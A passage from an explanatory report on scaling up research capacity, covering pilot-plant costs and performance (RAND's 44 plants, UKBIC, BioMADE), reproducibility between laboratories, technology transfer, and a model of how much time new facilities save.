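| 10 times | 4 times the cost | 10 times | 8 times |
| 100 times | 16 times | 100 times | 58 times |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 1,000 times | about 410 times |

A company that wants more of a chemical should therefore usually build bigger, until the equipment reaches its practical limits. A research programme usually can't save money this way, because each set of conditions needs its own tank. Ten 10,000-litre fermenters give ten results per run, compared with one from a single 100,000-litre fermenter, but by the same rule they cost about two and a half times as much in total.

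Researchers therefore want the smallest tank that still behaves like a factory's. Solids limit how far they can shrink it, because small pipes and valves clog easily. Gertenbach and Cooper note that the equipment that feeds in large particles can determine the size of the whole pilot plant.

### RAND's 44 plants

In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy was considering plants to make fuel from coal and shale, and their estimated costs kept rising. It paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. The plants made chemicals and refinery products or processed minerals, and cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars. Most used some new technology, and a few standard plants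 were included for comparison.

The companies had badly underestimated what the plants would cost. Estimates averaged 49% of the final cost at the research stage, 78% at the end of project definition, when managers usually commit to building, and 93% at the end of detailed engineering. These percentages exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in the planned output, which explained only about a quarter of the total underestimate. The estimates were worst for plants that relied heavily on unproven technology, had trouble with impurities during development, or had not yet studied their site in detail.

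Many plants also produced less than planned. Companies normally assume that a plant will run at 85–95% of its design capacity, but these plants averaged 72% in the second six months after start-up. Of the 43 with usable records, 22 ran below 85%, and nearly a quarter ran below 50%.

Merrow and colleagues found that four features predicted most of the variation:

- the number of steps that no commercial plant had used before
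- the share of the heat and material balances that came from earlier plants (these equations describe what flows in and out of each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment)
- how much trouble the company had with waste during development, on a scale of 0 to 5
- whether the plant handled mainly solids.

Their formula for output, as a percentage of design capacity, is 85.8 − 9.7 × (new steps) + 0.33 × (percentage of balances known) − 4.1 × (waste score), minus another 17.9 for a solids plant. It gives very different results for two invented plants:

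| | Liquids plant | Solids plant |
|---|---|---|
| New steps | 1 | 4 |
| Balances known from earlier plants | 70% | 25% |
| Waste score | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted output | 91% | 25% |

The formula explains 90% of the variation among the 43 plants, but it would probably do worse on new ones. The researchers chose the four features after testing many others on the same small sample. Companies picked which plants to offer, and engineers rated each plant's waste problems after they knew how well it had worked. Merrow and colleagues suggest relying more on the direction of each effect than on its exact size.

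The basic pattern, that plants with new steps perform worse, is easier to trust. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, and the others averaged 66%. Neither the total number of steps nor the plant's size made a difference once the researchers had allowed for the other features. A plant with many proven steps therefore seems fairly safe to copy, but a single unproven step can hold back the whole plant.

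### Does skipping the pilot stage pay?

Merrow and colleagues found no link between a company's pilot facilities and its plant's cost estimates or output, although the results above seem to support building pilot plants. Pilot plants could still have helped a great deal, because some of the data were missing. Companies also tended to build pilot plants only when they could not get the information any other way, so the hardest projects probably had the most piloting, which could have hidden the benefit.

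Later work on 41 mining and inorganic chemical projects supports piloting more directly. In a 1998 analysis summarised by Gertenbach and Cooper, an engineer called McNulty grouped the projects by how quickly they reached their design output. The best 23 passed 90% of that output within six months. They used mature technology and had thoroughly tested their risky steps at pilot scale. Three of the seven plants in the worst group closed within 36 months of starting up. Any pilot plants these projects had were for making product samples, not for testing the process.

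McNulty's groups do not show how much of the difference came from piloting, because the successful plants also used more familiar technology. Gertenbach and Cooper have an interest in the conclusion, since Hazen sells pilot work. But a pilot plant could reveal the problems they describe, such as impurities in recycled liquid.

Companies still start piloting too late, according to the *New Technology White Paper* from IPA, a consultancy that Merrow later founded. The paper says that companies working on recent recycling and renewable-energy projects often realize they need a pilot plant only when the first factory is already far advanced. Some then run the pilot plant on clean laboratory materials, which defeats much of its purpose.

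Haste can also lengthen a project. Companies had hurried several of the RAND plants that overran their schedules most at the start of the project. Palluzi writes in *We Don't Expect It to be a Problem* that a pilot plant's own start-up is often longer and harder than it needs to be, usually because of poor planning. *Beyond the Curves* (2026), by the engineering consultancy Hatch, uses theoretical curves to illustrate how a company that rushes commissioning could lose the time it saved because output then grows more slowly.

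Skipping the pilot can still be right for someone in a great hurry. Suppose a pilot stage would take 18 months and let the factory run at 85% of capacity, while a factory built without one would run at 50%. The factory without a pilot would stay ahead in total output for almost 44 months after it opened. Groves took roughly this risk in 1943.

The bet is worse for a company that plans many copies. Merrow and colleagues expect a second plant to work much better than the first, but only if its designers wait until the first is running, use what the first plant's staff have learned and avoid major new improvements. A company that orders a hundred copies before the first one works gives up most of that learning. It may also save little on construction, since Merrow and colleagues warn against assuming that the capital cost of synthetic-fuel plants will fall steeply as more are built.

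### A shared battery plant in Coventry

Batteries are hard to scale up partly because their electrodes start as powders, and plants that process solids averaged only 49% of design capacity in the RAND sample. A laboratory can make coin-sized cells by hand, but a factory coats long rolls of metal foil with a wet mixture of powders, then dries, presses and cuts them, assembles the cells, fills them with liquid and charges them for the first time. Small changes in the coating or humidity can ruin a cell.

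The UK Battery Industrialisation Centre (UKBIC) in Coventry lets companies try battery production on equipment they could not afford to buy. It cost £130 million and covers 18,500 square metres. The Engineer's *UK Battery Industrialisation Centre soon to be up and running* puts the specialist machinery at £60 million, so the building, its services and other costs made up more than half the total.

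The centre opened on 15 July 2021, five years after WMG, a manufacturing research group at the University of Warwick, first proposed it (WMG, 2021). Construction took less than five years, because that period starts with the proposal rather than the decision to build. Machinery Market reports that when the first machines arrived from Europe, the building's shell was complete but workers were still installing its gas, water and electricity. Spending more on the shell at that point would not have saved any time.

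A smaller centre opened much faster. WMG and CPI, a British organisation that helps companies develop manufacturing processes, launched a £12 million pilot centre for battery materials in June 2025 after an 18-month project, according to CPI's *Building the UK's battery manufacturing capability*. The 18 months probably exclude time spent on the proposal, and the centre's work is narrower than making whole cells.

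Any organisation with a battery technology can use UKBIC, and UKBIC's *Enabling Battery Technologies* invites companies worldwide to do so. Innovate UK's *UKBIC SME Credit Round 2*, now closed, offered small British firms a share of up to £1.5 million towards the cost of using it.

The Faraday Institution's *Battery Innovation Programme* reports more than 140 British developers and over 80 projects since the centre opened, or roughly 18 projects a year if the count runs to about the end of 2025. That is few for a £130 million plant, although a single project can involve many trial runs.

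UKBIC has since added a smaller line. It announced the line's first outside user, a British company, in November 2025, and a government minister formally opened the line in early 2026. UKBIC's *Industry Minister opens UK Battery Industrialisation Centre's new Flexible Pilot Line* (2026) describes the line as a cheaper and more adaptable step between the laboratory and full-scale production. The large line was probably too big for many of the experiments developers wanted to run, which fits the arithmetic of copies and size.

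More pilot lines would not shorten the tests that follow. If a battery has to survive 1,000 charges and a tester can complete four a day, the test takes 250 days. Faster charging would save time but would also strain the battery in ways that normal use does not.

### Three American fermentation plants

In industrial fermentation, microbes turn sugar or other feedstocks into products such as enzymes, detergents and ingredients for plastics. BioMADE, a non-profit institute backed by the US Department of Defense, is building a national network of pilot plants that companies can share.

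| Site | Cost | What BioMADE is doing | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple Grove, Minnesota | $132 million | converting a 122,000-square-foot commercial building | announced April 2025; contractor announced April 2026 |
| Near Ames, Iowa | $40 million | building a new 15,000-square-foot plant | chosen August 2025; groundbreaking November 2025; opening due 2027 |
| Hayward, California | at least $80 million | taking over and expanding a company's pilot plant of nearly 25,000 square feet | agreement announced |

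The public announcement of the Minnesota plant appeared in bioplastics MAGAZINE (2025) on 30 April 2025. Exactly a year later, *Burns & McDonnell Appointed EPC Contractor for BioMADE Pilot Plant Network Facility* (Faulkner, 2026) reported the appointment of a contractor. Converting an existing building had not yet saved any time, because design and contracting had to come first.

Decisions also took a long time in Iowa. The state was one of six finalists in 2024, according to Opportunity Iowa (2025), but BioMADE did not select it until August 2025. The groundbreaking came three months later. If the plant opens in 2027 as planned, that will be 14 to 25 months after the groundbreaking. BioMADE is paying $20 million, the state $10 million and Iowa State University up to $10 million. A government that chose the site itself and paid for the whole plant might have saved much of the year before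 the groundbreaking.

The two costs fit the six-tenths rule closely. The Minnesota building has about eight times the floor space of the Iowa one, so the rule predicts a cost of about $141 million, and the actual cost was $132 million. The close match is partly luck, because floor space is a poor measure of capacity and one plant is a conversion.

According to Iowa State University (2025), the Iowa plant will have one 10,000-litre fermenter, two 5,000-litre fermenters and equipment for recovering the product. If each run takes a week including cleaning, the three fermenters can complete about 150 runs a year. By the six-tenths rule, a plant with fermenters ten times the size would cost about $160 million and would still complete about 150 runs a year. Ten copies of the original plant would cost about $400 million and complete about 1,500.

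Companies will pay a fee for each service at the Iowa site. The Minnesota site will work like a contract manufacturer, with customers developing their processes on shared equipment, according to Western Builder. In California, the chemicals company Lygos is handing its pilot plant to BioMADE and will remain a major customer, according to *Non-Profit BioMADE Invests Over $200M in Two Bioindustrial Manufacturing Sites*.

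### Plants, operators or customers

BioMADE justifies the network by saying that the United States has too few such plants. Manufacturing USA, the federal network of institutes to which BioMADE belongs, describes a "critical lack" of them and says that American companies often have to go abroad. CPI says the same of British battery developers. Both organisations run or promote pilot plants, so they have an interest in reporting a shortage. Waiting times would be a better measure of the shortage, but operators rarely publish them.

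A company that goes abroad must have found room in a plant there, which points to a shortage in particular countries more than a worldwide one. The terms on offer suggest that customers are also short of money. Britain subsidised small firms to use a centre that taxpayers had already built, and Lygos gave up sole control of a plant it had built for itself. Many companies that need a pilot plant are young and have nothing to sell yet, so they may want far more runs than they can pay for.

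If AI systems supplied many promising processes and investors paid to test them, a shortage of customers would no longer be the limit, and the number of plants would matter more. A thousand copies of the Iowa plant would cost $40 billion. Gertenbach and Cooper stress that a pilot plant needs people with experience of running one, both to operate it and to turn its results into a factory design. If each copy needed 20 such people, a thousand would need 20,000, and most of them could get that experience only in the few pilot plants already running.

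## Getting the same result in a second laboratory

Pilot plants need experienced operators partly because no manual contains everything the operators know. Ordinary laboratories have the same problem. A second laboratory can have the same instruments, chemicals and written instructions as the first and still get different results. Until someone finds out why, nobody can safely combine the two sets of results, so the new laboratory adds less usable capacity than its equipment could provide.

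### A laser that nobody could build from written instructions

Some of the missing information is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people have, often without noticing, but haven't written down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist of science Harry Collins showed how much it can matter by tracing how scientists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

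By summer 1971, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were trying to, and Collins interviewed scientists at all of them. None of the scientists he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or from someone who had moved from one, and often had to go back with more questions after a first attempt failed.

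Even people with a working laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, the metal parts that the current passes between, and left the impression that the electrodes had to be very accurate. A British group found them impossible to make. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

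The scientists shared little, partly because they were competing. Several told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A company copying its own laboratory would have no reason to withhold information, but it could still pass on a mistaken belief about the electrodes.

Teaching also takes up the time of the few people who can do it. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for talks and conference appearances had stopped his development work for a full year. Collins writes in a later book that nobody learned to build the laser from a go-between who hadn't built one. If the same is true of a new laboratory method, only laboratories that already use it can teach it. Suppose each one can train one more every six months. The number then doubles twice a year and grows from one to a thousand in five years. If each can train three at a time, it takes two and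 a half years.

Most methods spread more easily than this laser did. The British Covid-19 laboratories could train volunteers in days because PCR was already a routine technique. The delay is likely to be longest for new methods, and an AI-driven research programme would presumably produce many of those.

### Mice in three cities

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, tested how closely three laboratories could match each other's results. They put eight genetic types of mice through the same six behavioural tests in Albany, New York; Edmonton, Canada; and Portland, Oregon. They matched the apparatus, food, lighting, handling and age of the mice, and started at the same local time on the same day.

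Large genetic differences generally showed up in all three cities. But the laboratory also affected nearly every measurement, sometimes strongly, and some of the smaller differences between types of mice depended on where the mice were tested. The researchers never found the cause. One experimenter in Edmonton was allergic to mice and wore a respirator during the tests, which might have disturbed the animals, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences between the cities.

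Crabbe and colleagues warned that when a scientist removes one gene and sees a small change in behaviour, the laboratory itself may have caused the change. Extra laboratories are therefore most useful for finding large effects. Several laboratories may have to run the same experiment before anyone can trust a small effect.

### A year spent on making worms live equally long

In 2013 the National Institute on Aging, an American government agency, set up the *Caenorhabditis* Intervention Testing Program, which was designed from the start to get results that agree between laboratories. Laboratories in California, New Jersey and Oregon test whether drugs lengthen the lives of tiny worms that normally live about three weeks. One of the program's leaders, Gordon Lithgow, already knew how hard this could be. *A long journey to reproducible results* begins with a colleague telephoning him after nearly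 a year of failed attempts to reproduce one of his results.

The three laboratories needed more than a year of pilot experiments to agree. At one stage their worms' lifespans differed by about three days because one laboratory counted age from when the egg hatched and the others from when it was laid. Worms also lived about a day longer when technicians handled them gently. The teams eventually bought the same batches of supplies and the same incubators, and grew their worms from a common stock.

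The effort worked. Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, measured the lifespans of 22 strains from three species at all three sites, with more than 21,000 observations. On average there was no difference between the laboratories. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in lifespan came from each source:

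| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Average difference between laboratories | none |
| Particular strains or species doing better in one laboratory than another | about 7–8% |
| Species and strain | about 20% |
| Repeat trials, and plates within a trial, in the same laboratory | about 15% |
| Unexplained differences between individual worms | 57% |

Repeat trials in one laboratory varied much more than the averages of different laboratories did. According to Lucanic and colleagues, repeating a test a month later could change the result as much as testing another species. In one strain, the worms died early in some trials and lived long in others, with no trials in between. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured feature of the environment is the cause. Their evidence suggests that the investigator, the site, the batch of supplies and the overall temperature and humidity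 are not responsible.

When a new laboratory's first trial gives a different result from the original, the new laboratory may not be at fault. To find out, both laboratories have to repeat the trial several times, and each repeat takes weeks if the trial uses worms.

Confirming results in this way uses a lot of capacity, so the Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program saves it for the most promising drugs. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) describes the current procedure. One laboratory first tests a drug on a single strain, at five doses in two trials, which makes ten combinations. If the drug lengthens life by at least 20% there and in a second species, all three laboratories test it on six strains in two trials each, which makes 36. By December 2024 the programme had tested more than 75 compounds and found 12 that reliably lengthened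 life by at least 20% across several strains and laboratories.

### Stirring and rocking

The cause of a disagreement between laboratories can be simple and still take a long time to find. Two well-known breast cancer laboratories, one in Berkeley, California, and one in Boston, wanted to study the different kinds of cell in breast tissue together. They used cell sorting, in which researchers attach fluorescent labels to cells and a machine separates the cells by the light they give off. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) reports that the laboratories used seemingly identical methods, reagents and tissue, but neither could reproduce the other's results. Each laboratory's own results were consistent, so neither had any sign of a problem until they compared them.

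Two laboratories took more than a year to find out why their cell-sorting results differed. Both used enzymes to break the tissue into single cells before sorting, but one stirred the mixture vigorously for some hours while the other rocked it gently for much longer, and the two treatments left different cells to sort. The scientists found this only when they worked side by side on the same tissue.

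Researchers who isolated cells from mouse mammary tissue had similar trouble with published methods. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports that the fast methods released very few of one important cell type when they tried them, while a slow overnight method worked reliably. They concluded that the fast methods were hard to use successfully without every detail from the scientists who had developed them, not that the methods were wrong.

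### Five centres and eight cancer drugs

To find out why laboratories get different results, five American research centres each measured how eight cancer drugs affected the growth of one line of human breast cells (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019, *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*). Every centre received identical cells, drugs and growth supplements and a detailed protocol, but for some drugs their first estimates of the dose that halves growth differed by up to 200-fold.

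Comparing the centres' results did not explain the gap, because most of the odd results did not recur. Niepel and colleagues write that "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible". So one centre broke the test into steps and deliberately varied them.

It found that one of the other centres had used a common chemical test instead of counting living cells under a microscope. The test estimates the number of cells from the amount of ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. Some drugs change the size or metabolism of cells without killing them, so the amount of ATP no longer reflects the number of cells. The two methods differed by about 0.6 for two of the drugs but by only 0.03 for a third, on a scale where 1 means no effect, 0 means that growth has stopped and −1 means that all the cells are dead. A centre that compared the methods only on the third drug would have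 missed the problem.

Another centre's image software counted dead cells as living. Cells also grew unevenly across the plastic plates, in patterns that often depended on the batch of plates. The way people plated and counted the cells mattered more than genetic differences between cell stocks, which the researchers had expected to be very important.

Two years after the first round, an experienced scientist and a newly hired technician repeated the measurements at the centre that had done the investigation. They used new batches of supplies but the same protocol and the same robots for dispensing drugs and washing plates. The technician's results matched the earlier ones. When the other centres repeated the test, following the protocol as closely as they could, most of their estimates agreed to within about 2.5-fold.

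That was much better than 200-fold, but the error was still larger than within one laboratory. The typical error in a drug's estimated potency was about 17% for the newcomer and about 40% across the centres. If the errors were random, cutting 40% to 17% by averaging would take four or five times as many measurements. Those measurements would also have to come from many centres, because repeating a test in one centre does not remove that centre's bias. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making a large study of this kind reproducible adds about 20% to its cost, which looks cheap by comparison.

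Some measurements are easier to reproduce than others. *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies* compared two large projects that had both tested 15 drugs on 471 of the same cancer cell lines, and found that their measurements of gene activity agreed well but many of their drug responses did not. A planner could therefore open new sites sooner for gene-activity measurements than for drug tests, if the research question allows a choice.

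### Copy everything, then check

Companies that run the same process in several factories have long faced this problem. Intel develops each new chip process at one site and then moves it to others. In the 1980s, engineers at each new plant could choose better machines or improve the recipe, and the new plants often made fewer working chips than the original. Intel responded with a rule called Copy Exactly, which McDonald (1998), an Intel engineer, describes in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*. Engineers must copy everything that might affect the process unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit.

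Engineers then compare the plants in stages. They start with inputs such as temperatures and gas flows, then compare the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film, and finally electrical tests and the share of finished chips that work. If the plants differ at any stage, the engineers look for the cause instead of adjusting a machine to hide the difference. This makes a fault much easier to find, because they can see where the plants first differ.

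Copy Exactly shortens the period in which a new plant underperforms, but it doesn't speed up construction or the delivery of machines. It also depends on suppliers continuing to sell the same machines, which may be hard to ensure for someone who builds a thousand laboratories over ten years. It can only copy a process that already works. Rapidus's engineers trained with IBM, but IBM had no production plant for that generation of chips for them to copy.

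Drug companies call the same job technology transfer. The experienced site, called the sending unit, gives the receiving unit documents, samples and training. The two often start with the laboratory tests. Both sites test the same batch, and their results have to agree within limits they set in advance. Without this check, they couldn't tell whether a difference between two batches of medicine came from the process or the measurement. The receiving unit then makes trial batches, followed by the validation batches that regulators require.

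A common industry rule of thumb is that moving an established product to a new site takes 18 to 30 months, including waits for regulators and for gaps in the factory's schedule. BioNTech was much faster in Marburg, partly because it took over a working plant with experienced staff.

Exact copying can also hide the limits of a result. The worm programme found that a compound called NP1 lengthened life by about 30% in all three tested strains of the standard laboratory species, but shortened it by about 30% in one strain of a related species. Three laboratories that used only the standard species would have agreed on a result that doesn't hold more widely. A research network could copy its measurement methods exactly but vary the cells, animals or materials it studies, so that disagreements are more likely to come from biology than from technique.

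### What a robot's instructions leave out

A robot's protocol is a file that can be copied without error, and an instruction such as "mix gently" has to be written in it as a speed and a duration. If the laboratories in Berkeley and Boston had used programmed shakers, they could have found their difference in minutes by comparing two files. Robots also record what they do and can place samples in random positions on a plate, as they did in the drug study, which reduces the effect of uneven growth on the results. This is the best argument that automated laboratories will be easier to copy than ordinary ones, and the newcomer's success in the drug study supports it.

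But the file describes only what the robot does, not the batch of plastic plates, the water quality, the room's humidity or how far an instrument has drifted since its last calibration. Even within one company, Ginkgo's best protein recipe worked far better in tubes than in the robots' plates. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe an AI system that sets up its own robotic experiments, but they still expect procedures from one laboratory to need local checks in another.

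The obvious test is to run one protocol on identical robots at two sites and compare the results, but no one seems to have published such a test. The closest work may be *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories* (2024), in which robots in Cambridge and Singapore shared a three-day search for better conditions for one chemical reaction. That is a different task from checking whether two sites get the same result. The universities that are getting Ginkgo's robotic laboratories could settle much of the question by running one standard experiment many times at each site.

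### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

People still do much of the work that robots can't, so it matters whether AI can teach hands-on skill. The best evidence so far is discouraging. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help and 6.6% of those without it.

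If the groups were about equal in size, that is four successes against five. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it rules out the idea that mid-2025 AI models could turn most novices into competent technicians. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Beginners working alone also face a harder task than a new laboratory normally would, because it would have some experienced staff. The technician in the drug study learned in a team that already knew the method.

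AI may be more useful for finding out why two laboratories disagree. The centres in the drug study tested suspected causes a few at a time. If an AI system listed ten possible causes, each with two settings, there would be 1,024 combinations. These would fit on three 384-well plates if every cause could vary from well to well. Some can't, such as the batch of plates or the incubator, so the real experiment would be larger. But each round of the drug test takes about four days, so a robotic laboratory could test many possible causes in a few weeks.

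This works only if the real cause is on the list. An AI system could read thousands of protocols and might well have suggested stirring, or the difference between laying and hatching. But the worm researchers have already checked the obvious explanations for why their trials vary, and each new guess takes at least one worm's lifetime to test.

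## How much time extra facilities can save

If a new laboratory's results differ from an older one's, its staff have to find out why before the results count, and this delays the work just as a late delivery or a missing permit would. One can calculate how much these delays matter by comparing how long a research programme takes in existing laboratories with how long it takes if more are built.

### The formula

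Suppose a programme needs N experiments and existing laboratories can run K a month. Without new facilities it takes N/K months. New facilities open B months after the decision to build, and from then on the old and new laboratories together can run m × K experiments a month. By that time the old ones have finished K × B experiments. If N is larger than K × B, the rest run at the higher rate, and the programme takes

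B + (N − K×B) / (m×K) months.

If R rounds must run in sequence and each takes c months, the programme takes at least R × c months or the time given by the formula above, whichever is longer.

A programme of 60,000 experiments would take 60 months in existing laboratories that can run 1,000 a month. If new facilities raise capacity tenfold after 24 months, the remaining 36,000 experiments take another 3.6 months. The programme then takes 27.6 months in total, which is 2.2 times as fast. If the same facilities open after six months, it takes 11.4 months, which is 5.3 times as fast.

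If the programme needs at least 20 monthly rounds, it can't finish before month 20, so the gain from the six-month facilities falls to threefold. The gain from the 24-month facilities stays at 2.2-fold, because that programme would take longer than 20 months anyway. In this case, opening the facilities earlier than about month 16 saves no time.

### Bigger or sooner

This table gives the elapsed time in months for the same 60,000 experiments, ignoring the rounds:

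| Capacity after opening | Opens after 24 months | After 12 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 42.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| 10 times | 27.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| 100 times | 24.4 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 times | 24.0 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

As m grows without limit, the elapsed time approaches B. A 24-month wait therefore caps the gain at 2.5-fold and a six-month wait caps it at tenfold. The formula can also be rearranged:

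months saved = (N/K − B) × (1 − 1/m).

The first bracket is the number of months the old laboratories would still need to finish the work when the new ones open. The second is the share of that time the new capacity saves, which is 50% if capacity doubles, 90% if it rises tenfold and 99% if it rises a hundredfold. In this programme, raising capacity a thousandfold instead of tenfold saves a further 3.6 months if the new laboratories take 24 months to open, and 5.3 months if they take six.

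If AI systems proposed a much larger programme of 60 million worthwhile experiments, the existing laboratories would need 5,000 years to finish it. Including a 24-month wait for new facilities, ten times the capacity would finish the work in about 500 years and a thousand times the capacity in seven. A planner can tell which situation applies by comparing m with N / (K × B). If m is larger, shortening the wait by a few per cent saves more time than raising capacity by the same percentage.

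The wait may also grow with the size of the expansion. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of AI computing adds about a year to lead times, from about half a year for buying chips to four or five years for a new chip plant. If laboratories followed the same pattern and a tenfold expansion took 12 months to open, a hundredfold expansion would take 24 months and a thousandfold one 36. The 60,000 experiments would then be finished after 16.8 months with the tenfold expansion and 36 months with the thousandfold one. An owner who wanted the thousandfold expansion would do better to open it in stages, and the first stage would finish this programme before the others were ready.

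### When building is not worth starting

If K × B is at least N, the existing laboratories finish by the time the new ones open, so the new ones save no time. At 1,000 experiments a month and a 24-month wait, this is true of any programme of up to 24,000 experiments. Ten times the capacity would shorten a programme of 30,000 experiments from 30 months to 24.6, and few owners would expand that much to save about five months.

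Extra laboratories also save no time if the need to do experiments in sequence already sets the pace. If the 60,000 experiments had to be done in 60 successive monthly rounds of 1,000, the existing laboratories could keep up.

Many programmes are searches that stop when they find an answer. If the answer is equally likely to be anywhere among the 60,000 experiments, there is a 40% chance that the existing laboratories find it in the first 24 months. The search would take 30 months on average without new facilities and about 20 with them, which is only 1.5 times faster. But the facilities could also be used for later programmes, and the next 60,000 experiments would take six months because the facilities would already be built.

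### Start-up losses and unusable results

The times calculated so far are for new facilities that reach full output on the day they open. If their output instead rises steadily over a year, the programme that took 11.4 months would take 16.7.

If a third of the new laboratories' results were found to be unusable and thrown away, that programme would take 13.7 months. Undetected errors are worse because they can send later rounds in the wrong direction, which the formula does not account for.

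Hiring more people may not shorten the start-up period much. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that gained experience faster had lower success rates. The difference was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Clinics that gained experience quickly may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a laboratory running ten times as many experiments in its first month does not learn ten times as much.

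The formula also assumes that a programme can postpone experiments until more capacity is available. Suppose the experiments come in 20 equal rounds of 3,000. The old laboratories need three months for each round, so if the new ones open after six months, two rounds are finished and the other 18 take a month each. The total is 24 months, compared with a minimum of 20. If the new ones open after 24 months, the total is 36 months, compared with a minimum of 27.6. Researchers can avoid most of this extra time by keeping the early rounds small.

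### What it costs to try everything at once

A team can also save time by spending more to try several approaches to a problem at once. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, calculated what this costs when nobody knows which approach will work. In his basic model, every approach costs the same, takes one period and has the same chance of success, and the team stops when one succeeds.

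One of his examples has ten approaches, each with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is 89%, whatever the schedule. The expected cost depends on how many the team runs at a time:

| Approaches run at a time | Expected cost (in approaches) | Expected time (in periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Running them in pairs nearly halves the time and costs 11% more. Running all ten at once instead of five at a time saves only a quarter of the time and costs 51% more. Scherer shows that, in general, each further saving in time costs more than the last.

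Rushing adds more to the cost when the team wants to be nearly certain of success. If it plans enough approaches for a 99% chance, running them all at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25 periods, compared with only 1.4 times as much for a 50% chance. The cheapest schedules start small, as a team waiting for new laboratories would have to do anyway. For 60 approaches over six periods, the cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17, though it saves only about 3% compared with running ten in each period.

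Learning is another reason to work in sequence, because a team that starts everything on the same day can't use one result to improve the next attempt. Scherer concludes that paying for speed is most worthwhile when success would bring large benefits in every period. His paper presents a theoretical model and uses no project data, so it explains why faster work should cost more but not how much more.

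Trying two designs at once can sometimes save money as well as time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example by the economist Richard Nelson about a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built side by side, it is $88 million and 50.8 months, because the air force is less likely to have only a poor design to develop. Building as many as three prototypes one after another, and stopping at the first good one, has the lowest expected cost at $80.4 million, but takes an expected 65.7 months.

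### Measured costs of haste

Economists measure the trade-off between time and cost with an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. If the elasticity is 2, finishing 10% sooner costs roughly 20% more.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied 29 product innovations. They analysed what made it more or less expensive to speed up a project, and compared how long each project took with its most profitable duration. The comparison depended on managers' estimates, and managers may not know what a project would have cost at a different speed.

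The most relevant evidence on copying a laboratory probably comes from *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, which examined 20 manufacturing plants that companies set up abroad with American technology. Faster projects cost more, and each percent of time saved raised costs by a larger percentage for large plants and for technology that nobody had used commercially before. Hurrying a small copy of a proven laboratory should therefore add proportionally less to its cost than hurrying a large one of a new kind, although 20 projects is a small sample.

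By contrast, a much larger study, *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), estimated that finishing one month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million across 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. It would have raised the cost of only about 12% of them.

The results are compatible if most projects run more slowly than the speed at which they would cost least. The owner of a slow project still pays for managers, offices and hired equipment every month. Bernard Schriever, the general in charge of the US Air Force's ballistic missiles, told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest, and Scherer attributes this view to such overheads. An owner might then be able to save the first few months at no extra cost but have to pay steeply to save more.

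The oil and gas estimate may still make fast construction look better than it is. A project that runs into trouble usually becomes both late and expensive, and statistical methods can't fully separate the cost of the trouble from the cost of the delay. Oil companies also build similar installations repeatedly, whereas many builders of AI-driven laboratories would be new to the work.

Some organisations are faster and cheaper than others. Mansfield (1988) compared about 200 Japanese and American firms and found that the Japanese firms had substantial advantages in the time and cost of innovation in machinery, but negligible ones in chemicals. They did especially well when they started from technology developed elsewhere, as a company copying a laboratory does.

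These studies contain little about cutting a schedule by three-quarters. Epoch AI notes that the AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, but that there is little evidence on how much extra spending can generally shorten lead times.

### Crowded building sites

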